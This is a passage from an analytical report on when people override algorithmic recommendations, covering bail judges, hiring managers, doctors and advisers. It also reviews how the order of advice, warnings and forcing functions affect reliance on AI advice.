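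When officers can change a tool's recommendation before the judge sees it, it is hard to know whose overrides a study is counting. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, officers change 15 of these recommendations to detention, and the judge follows every recommendation in the officers' reports. The judge's adherence rate is 100% measured against the reports, but 85% measured against the tool's original output, because the officers' 15 overrides are counted as the judge's. If the officers had instead changed the answers behind the score, there would be no record of the original recommendations, and both methods would give 100%.

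Riley classifies overrides by whether a policy governs them, whether they leave a record, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. Researchers who rely on administrative data can count only those that leave a record. Riley's interviews show that unrecorded overrides also happen, but not how often. Auditors could recalculate a sample of scores from the original records, as Bushway and colleagues did with Maryland's worksheets. This wouldn't settle questions such as whether working 25 hours a week counts as having a job.

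Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews. A judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative. The adherence rate excludes these cases because there is no recommendation to follow or override. Goh and colleagues also had to exclude defendants who declined to be interviewed.

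### When judges cite the score

Judges' own accounts may offer some evidence of how the scores influence them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges described using the scores selectively. Some relied on them mainly when they had no time to read the file, and one paid attention only to very high or very low scores.

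Judges were also selective about when they mentioned the scores in court. Many hearings opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. Judges would cite the score when it supported what they wanted to do. Otherwise, they tended to say "despite the" score and then give a brief moral assessment of the case. In one hearing, a judge interrupted a public defender who was citing the defendant's low score, and ordered detention because the defendant had used a high-capacity gun magazine.

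Judges' general accounts of their own behaviour may not be reliable either. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. In RAND's figures and New York's felony cases, many judges seem to depart from the recommendations more than this implies, although the studies cover different places and years.

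A judge who cites a score to justify a decision may also have been influenced by it. One judge told Esthappan that he sometimes used the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. A transcript of such a hearing would not show whether, without the score, he would still have released the defendant or would have given in to the victim.

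## Whether departures improve decisions

Suppose a bail algorithm recommends detaining a man because he has missed three court dates, and the judge releases him. The judge may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as that the man was in hospital on all three dates. Or the judge may just have liked the man's appearance. Court records count the release as an override in either case, so override rates like New York's can't show whether judges improve on the algorithm's advice. To find out, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the judge had followed the algorithm.

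### The outcomes nobody sees

In a hypothetical group of ten defendants, a judge and an algorithm would each release eight, including the same six. The judge releases Ian and Jack, whom the algorithm would have detained, and detains Gina and Hal, whom the algorithm would have released. Ian then misses his court date.

The judge's choice was the better one, despite looking bad, if Gina and Hal would both have missed court. Nobody can know whether they would have, because they were in jail. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, which arises when an outcome is observed only for some decisions. Misconduct, for example, is observed only among people who were released.

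The judge may have detained Gina and Hal because of something worrying that their scores missed. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, had they been released, makes the algorithm look safer than it is.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges saw a recommendation and separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends.

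A judge who releases 60% of defendants will usually see less misconduct among them than one who releases 90%, because only the safest are released. This difference shows how much risk each judge accepts, not how well each predicts it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the judge's misconduct rate with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

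Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 120 (15%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 800 people, those with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 700 of those, and 84 of them committed misconduct. The other 100 stayed in jail, so we don't know how many would have committed misconduct. If none would have, the algorithm's rate is 84 ÷ 800, or 10.5%. If all would have, it is 184 ÷ 800, or 23%. The judge's 15% falls between these figures, so it could be better or worse than the algorithm's rate.

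The other judges' decisions can narrow this range. The city's bail court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge's low-scoring defendants should therefore be about equally risky on average. Suppose judges who released 80% of these defendants saw a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who released 90% saw 12.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%. If everyone were released, no outcomes would be missing, so 13% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole low-scoring group. The algorithm would release this same group, so 13% is also its estimated misconduct rate.

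The judge's rate is therefore 2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, which is 16 more cases of misconduct among 800 people. The whole difference comes from defendants on whom the judge and the algorithm disagreed. The judge released 100 high-scoring defendants, 36 of whom committed misconduct, and detained 100 low-scoring defendants, an estimated 20 of whom would have committed misconduct if released.

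Angelova and colleagues repeated this with different cut-offs to cover the range of the judges' release rates. They then estimated how many judges did better than the algorithm and how many did worse.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% of judges did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. In the abstract of their 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and say that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures are from the 2023 working paper.

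The comparison with chance is surprising, because the judges followed the recommendation in 82% of cases. The working paper's averages allow a rough check:

| Who goes home | Misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| The people the judges released | 15.9% |
| Everyone | 14.7% |
| The same share of each risk group as the judges released, chosen at random | about 14.4% |
| The people the algorithm recommended releasing | 13.8% |

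The third row follows from the other estimates and the judges' override rates. The judges would apparently have done better by overriding just as often but choosing the cases at random. To do worse than that, they must have tended to detain the safer people in each risk group and release the riskier ones.

This part of the result is uncertain. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the judges as a group may have done no worse than chance. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. The 90% estimate is more precise, with an interval of about 78% to 100%.

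The first two rows also mean that if the city had released everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would have been lower. Angelova and colleagues estimate that this would have freed about 1,950 more people a year. But the number of defendants who committed misconduct would have risen from about 132 to about 147 per 1,000, because judges had released only 83% of defendants.

The 90% is also an estimate, not a count of individual judges known to be worse than the algorithm. A judge whose true misconduct rate is 2 points above the algorithm's will, after releasing 500 people, appear better than the algorithm about one time in ten by luck. The raw share of judges with higher misconduct rates than the algorithm was well below 90% before Angelova and colleagues adjusted it for this noise. A second method of adjustment gave 92%.

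Luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges, though. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the second half was, on average, about 0.7 points above it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Without using the random assignment of cases, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Those bounds come from assuming that every detained person would have behaved well if released, or that every one would have behaved badly. Their result therefore depends on extending the line to a release rate of 100%.

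The line doesn't have to be extended far, because some judges released more than 95% of all defendants, and at the lower risk scores at least one judge usually released everybody. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge in each group, then made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Using a curve instead of a straight line also made little difference.

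Because there are few judges, one or two of them can change conclusions about which kinds of judge do well. The small number of judges matters less for the average gap of 2.4 points, which is based on tens of thousands of cases and has a standard error of 0.5.

The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires them to consider only that, but a judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, the results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

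The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges did have smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among people with the same potential for misconduct. Judges might also favour particular kinds of defendant for other reasons, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

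These checks can't detect a goal that the data doesn't record. For example, a judge may release a single mother despite a somewhat higher risk because her children would otherwise go into care. Under this method, the release counts as poor prediction. It departs from the legal standard, but many people would not call it a bad decision.

The method also treats each defendant's potential for misconduct as fixed, although judges can influence how people behave after release. A judge who orders drug treatment or regular check-ins may prevent some misconduct, and would then appear to be good at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that money bail does not change people's behaviour, but treatment or supervision still might.

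### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classified the judges as "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and as "high-skill" otherwise. Some high-skill judges may therefore be slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the low-skill group and 1.5 points lower in the high-skill group.

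The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and this many characteristics tested, one such result could be due to chance.

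The groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come from how they used other information, or from luck. Luck could play a part because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results.

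Most of the information the algorithm didn't use was in the report in front of the judge. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although these details did little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such a flag was predictive. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and ability to pay.

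The weaker judges also reacted more to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. In these cases, someone had been arrested for a killing or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the four shifts after hearing such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

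This kind of inconsistency raises misconduct even if a judge always ranks defendants correctly by risk. If a judge releases 90% of defendants one week and 70% the next, some people detained in the second week will be safer than some released in the first. Releasing 80% in both weeks would have avoided this. Angelova and colleagues attribute the reaction to judges giving too much weight to a vivid event, but fear of blame could produce the same pattern, because judges may think a scandal is more likely just after such a case.

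### Hiring managers and heart patients

Employers also face a selective labels problem, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test, which rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Half of the new hires left within about three months, so the companies wanted people who would stay. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

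Hoffman and colleagues count one exception each time a manager hires an applicant over another with a better colour. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That makes four exceptions, because the yellow was hired over the four remaining greens. The maximum possible was 16, if the manager had hired both reds over the eight other applicants. The exception rate is therefore 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

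Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicants at the same location and found that a rate of exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

Some of these exceptions may not have been real, because the data didn't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant had declined.

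A few of the missing outcomes are available because managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired them later. Green applicants who were passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer in the job than the red applicant hired first. Those passed over for a yellow applicant stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

At the companies that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so there was no sign that they were giving up longer stays in exchange for faster workers. Some exceptions may still have been good, since a manager who made a few good ones and many bad ones would have a poor average.

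In medicine, randomized trials can supply the missing outcomes. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. A guideline recommends using the CHADS2 score to decide whom to treat. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for a previous stroke.

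Abaluck and colleagues searched the notes of about 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system for the first time each doctor mentioned the score. After that first mention, the doctors treated somewhat fewer low-risk patients and slightly more high-risk ones. But they still went against the guideline in over 40% of cases, so ignorance of it did not explain most departures.

To judge these departures, Abaluck and colleagues used data from eight trials to estimate how much each kind of patient would benefit from treatment. As in the bail study, they held the total fixed, here the number of patients treated, and changed only who was chosen. Treating everyone would prevent 409 strokes a year per 10,000 patients. The doctors treated about half of the patients, and the alternatives compare like this:

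| Who gets treated | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' choices | 49.4% | 202 |
| Patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% | 230 |
| Patients with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% | 247 |

The doctors did about as well as chance, since treating half of the patients at random would prevent about half of the preventable strokes. Strictly following the existing score would have prevented 14% more strokes than the doctors did, and following the best rule would have prevented 22% more.

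This table does not take into account any effort by the doctors to avoid bleeding, and doctors do hesitate to treat frail, elderly patients. But the best rule would still have prevented 19% more strokes per bleed caused if it had been applied separately among patients with similar chances of dying. Data on the risks of bleeding and falling also explained little about which patients the doctors treated. The doctors may have noticed something that was in neither the trials nor the medical records, in which case the table understates how well they did. The table is also based on the assumption that blood thinners work as well for veterans as they did for the patients in the trials.

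### Departures by people who know more

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines for prescription drugs. Patients with no doctor in their close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The rate for doctors and their partners, parents and children was 3.8 percentage points lower, after adjusting for differences such as income and education. This suggests that departures don't come mostly from ignorance, because if they did, the best-informed people should follow guidelines most closely.

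The gap was larger for guidelines with weaker evidence behind them, as one would expect if doctors know which advice they can safely ignore. But it remained for guidelines with strong evidence. Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors and their families became healthier as a result, so these patients may have been well informed or overconfident.

The gap was largest for antibiotics. The guidelines restrict these drugs partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria. A doctor who gives a sick daughter a stronger antibiotic than the guideline advises may be right about what is best for her and still leave other people worse off. Whether such a departure improves the decision depends on whether other people's health is counted as well as hers.

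College advisers have more chance than most decision-makers to learn things that are missing from an algorithm's data. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and specially trained advisers met them and decided what to do. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 5,269 meetings. The advisers chose from 20 kinds of intervention, such as telling a student to change their schedule or see an instructor. In their notes, they recorded money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that the university's data did not cover.

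Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs that the advisers used this knowledge. Suppose an adviser sends only one of two students with identical records to see an instructor. If the adviser chose at random and the visit had no effect, the two should do equally well on average afterwards. If students who get the intervention consistently do better or worse than others with the same records, the adviser may have known something the records don't show. Five kinds of intervention passed this test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of all interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

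The test can show only that expert targeting is plausible. An intervention that helps everyone would also pass, even if advisers assigned it at random. So would one given to students who were already doing worse for reasons the adviser had noticed, even if it did them no good. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, and they prove that records of this kind can't establish it on their own.

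In a randomized trial, the whole advising programme at Georgia State had raised the graduation rate by 7% after six years. But students in the programme got the software, trained advisers and regular reviews of their degree plans together, so the trial doesn't show how much the advisers' judgement contributed. Georgia State was also the only one of the 11 institutions in the trial with a significant benefit.

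### When discretion pays

The advisers may have done better than the bail judges because they talked to people first. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked no questions. Judges therefore had little chance to learn, for example, that a defendant had missed court because he was in hospital. The same judges might have done better with longer hearings, and the result may not apply to courts where judges hear more.

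Private information is also more valuable when the algorithm has little data. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a field experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha ran at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode 71% of the software's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. However, overrides raised profitability for new products with growing sales. The software had little sales history for these products, so the merchants' knowledge was more useful. Overrides lowered profitability for declining products, which had long sales histories.

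Sometimes workers know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't take into account. At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software recommended a box size for each order but ignored that some items can be folded or squashed. Warehouse workers packed some of these orders in smaller boxes than it recommended. But they also moved other orders to larger boxes, possibly because larger boxes are easier to pack. If so, they saved themselves effort at the company's expense, so even a well-informed departure can be bad for the employer if the worker has different goals.

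People with useful information may not improve decisions if they choose badly which recommendations to override. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Such monitors could have a low override rate and still miss most of the algorithm's errors.

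People could get better at choosing when to override if they found out how their earlier overrides had turned out, but selective labels make those outcomes hard to observe, for them as well as for researchers. The hiring managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns whether a machine was right only after ordering a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational doctor in this model may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may overrule it indefinitely.

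## When and how to show a recommendation

If people rarely learn which of their overrides were mistakes, they may need help from how the advice is displayed. A designer can show the advice immediately or ask for the user's judgement first, add a warning or a confidence rating, and make the advice easy or laborious to reject. Most of these choices affect how often people follow both correct and incorrect advice.

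### Judgement first or advice first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that flagged any finding it scored at 60% or more. Eleven saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could change their answers.

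Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% among those who made their own judgment first. To check whether the flags were responsible, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings that scored just above and just below 60%. Scoring above 60% raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by 24 percentage points when the flags appeared from the start, and by 11 points when they appeared later. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference (67% against 65%).

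On the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, where the correct answer is most certain, accuracy was as follows:

| Order | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judgement first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, though with so few participants both differences could be due to chance. Across all findings, their accuracy was 91% when they saw the advice immediately and 90% when they judged first. The AI alone scored 94%. Radiologists who judged first could have gained accuracy by deferring to it more, but they revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They also found the AI less useful. Recording a diagnosis first did not make them noticeably slower.

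A larger trial with doctors, published in 2026, also found little difference in overall scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 US doctors to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could read the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the other wrote down their answers first. The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. This difference was statistically significant, but the trial was exploratory and made several comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

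The order also affected the AI. In the group that judged first, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues found in 58 cases that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but 3% of the time when the AI did. Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's answers did not always work. A second opinion that repeats the first has little value, so a system that asks for the doctor's judgement first should withhold it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

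Seeing advice first can push people away from it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than among people who judged first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, those who judged first were more accurate, and both groups did better than people with no advice. These participants were estimating quantities, so they could treat the advice as a starting point and move away from it. A radiologist who must report a finding as present or absent can't do that, which may explain why the results differ.

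People can resist advice without first recording an answer of their own. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when people saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

It is less clear whether the best order depends on what people know about the advice's accuracy. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment, built around a series of aviation-inspired forecasts, that varies both the order and whether people are warned about accuracy. So far Suffel has published only the design. If warnings mainly help people who see the advice first, a designer might not need both measures.

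### Using the first judgement as a baseline

Asking for a judgement first also provides the baseline for most measures of departure and influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, measures reliance by comparing people's first and final answers.

Everett and colleagues had one group of doctors judge cases before seeing the AI's opinion and again afterwards. This group scored 75% before and 82% afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. There are no such figures for the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first.

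But a recorded answer can also become an anchor, as it may have done for the Korean students who rated companies' credit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after adjusting for whether each answer was right. If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, someone who would switch half the time at one level of confidence would switch about 37% of the time at the next level up.

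To get a baseline, a court could ask judges for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases before showing them the recommendation. In the other cases, it could show the recommendation immediately.

Another option is to stop showing the advice to the person who makes the first judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 decisions from 10 existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. It requires a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also works badly when people can barely do the task,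 because the tiebreaker is then little better than chance.

### Warnings and confidence ratings

The COMPAS disclaimer, a general warning about the tool, had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. A rating for each case might work better because people could use it to judge when to be careful.

The warning-signal trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026), tested both kinds of information together. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. To produce each rating, the researchers averaged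 ratings from three language models from different families.

Doctors given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference is about half the gap in scores between error-free and flawed advice in the group's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

According to its registration, the trial's main purpose was to test whether the warnings reduce the acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The 7.6-point gain doesn't show whether they do, because it is an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from rejecting bad advice, scores on the three flawed cases rose by about 15 points. But green lights may also have persuaded doctors to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. Separating these effects would require separate scores for the flawed and the sound recommendations.

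The traffic light also gave doctors new information. A red light meant that three other AI models had rated the recommendation as doubtful, which is close to having three more opinions. The doctors may therefore have done better because they knew more, without scrutinizing ChatGPT's reasoning any harder. A hospital might be happy with either kind of improvement, but if the benefit came from the ratings, it depends on how often the other models detect ChatGPT's mistakes. The benchmark figure may have contributed nothing, or even done harm. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, presumably far more than a doctor would expect from the benchmark.

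Showing an AI's uncertainty can also lead people to reject good advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a trial in which pharmacists checked whether a bottle contained the right medication. When the medication was correct and the AI suggested accepting it, pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject the medication than those whose AI showed no uncertainty or those who worked alone. However, pharmacists could rely too much on the AI without an uncertainty display when its advice was wrong.

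Cited sources can also serve as a confidence signal. CORA's users were more willing to adopt answers that a source seemed to support, which was reasonable. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 93% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources saw support for its answer, and on 66% of questions when they did not.

Explanations seem to be of limited help. Benk and Miller found that they made people more willing to say yes but no more accurate. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong across 16 sets of results in which the AI gave explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. An explanation that points to one line of a contract meets that condition.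 A list of the factors behind a risk score probably doesn't, because the judge still has to work out how much risk they add up to.

A system can also express doubt by giving no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that skipped some of them. They told users that the second AI advised selectively, but they chose the skipped decisions at random, so its advice was no better than the first AI's. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring, while other people tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the results don't show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

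### Making people do more work

People may let errors through because correcting them takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures. Each participant saw ten tables. Some only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

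People who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasize the missed errors, but overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% when people had to supply a correction and 66% when they didn't, and the difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

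The result depends on how often the suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. If a tool were right nine times out of ten, wrongly rejected figures would affect accuracy more and missed errors would affect it less. If people behaved the same way, the extra work would improve accuracy more than it did here. A hospital might still want to make rejection easy if one missed error could kill a patient.

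Some of the missed errors had little to do with effort. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typing error, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what to count. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. People with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors and were less accurate.

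Designers can also add a step before a person accepts the advice. Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision and make people think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, such as checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and having to name an alternative diagnosis. An AI system can prompt the user for a judgement before showing its advice, show the advice only on request, or make the user wait for it.

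In studies that Fogliato and colleagues review, cognitive forcing measures improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but slowed decisions. The measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. However, *AI Watchdog* describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. This was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

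One way to limit the annoyance is to slow people down only when they seem too trusting. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Users whose trust was below 5 saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but this did not make them more willing to use good advice.

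Extra time also helped people reject errors planted in the AI's advice in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment. But Collins points out that in the second experiment, every condition that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow correct advice less often.

### The net-benefit test

A feature of this kind improves accuracy only if the mistakes it prevents outnumber the corrections it loses. Assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. For yes-or-no decisions, the feature then matters only when the person and the AI disagree:

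change in correct decisions = W × (drop in following wrong advice) − R × (drop in following right advice)

W is the number of cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and R is the number in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right.

Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans and would be right on 700 of them alone. The AI is right on 800, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The AI is therefore right on 80% of the 300 scans the doctor would get wrong (R = 240) and wrong on 20% of the 700 the doctor would get right (W = 140). The hospital makes the doctor pause before accepting the AI's answer.

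| Type of disagreement | AI followed without the pause | AI followed with the pause | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, doctor right (140 scans) | 40% | 25% | +21 |
| AI right, doctor wrong (240 scans) | 60% | 50% | −24 |

The pause reduces the following of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and of right advice by only 10, yet the doctor ends up with three fewer correct decisions. To break even, the first drop would have to be 240 ÷ 140, or about 1.7 times as large as the second. (This counts all mistakes equally. If the 21 prevented mistakes were mostly missed tumours and the 24 new ones mostly false alarms, the pause could still be worthwhile.)

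The same reasoning applies to the veterinary radiologists. When they judged first, their accuracy was 2 points lower if the AI was right and 4 points higher if it was wrong. If those estimates are accurate, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and it was right on 94% of all findings.

A change that makes people follow more wrong advice can still improve accuracy overall. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people who saw advice that contradicted them adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. When independent tiebreakers settled such disagreements instead, they sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. The AI correctly contradicted the first person in 21% of all cases and wrongly did so in 13%, so using tiebreakers gained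 about 8 correct decisions per 100 cases and lost about 4.

Experiments with planted errors can make a protective feature look better than it would be in use. If researchers tested the pause with an AI that was wrong on half the scans, W would be 350 and R would be 150. With the same changes in the doctor's behaviour, the pause would add about 37 correct decisions per 1,000 instead of losing three. If researchers report separate rates for right and wrong advice, a hospital can redo the calculation with its own AI's error rate, though its doctors may behave differently once they are used to an AI that is usually right.

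## Designing advice for people who do not always follow it

A designer who knows how people depart from an algorithm's advice can change the advice and how the screen displays it. An employer or a court can also change the rules on when people may depart from the advice.

### When the best decision is the wrong advice

Designers often choose the recommendation that would work best if everyone obeyed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how this can backfire when one decision leads to another. In their model, a person has a usual way of working. At each step they follow the algorithm with probability θ (the adherence level) and otherwise do what they usually do:

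chance of an action = θ × chance under the advice + (1 − θ) × chance under usual practice

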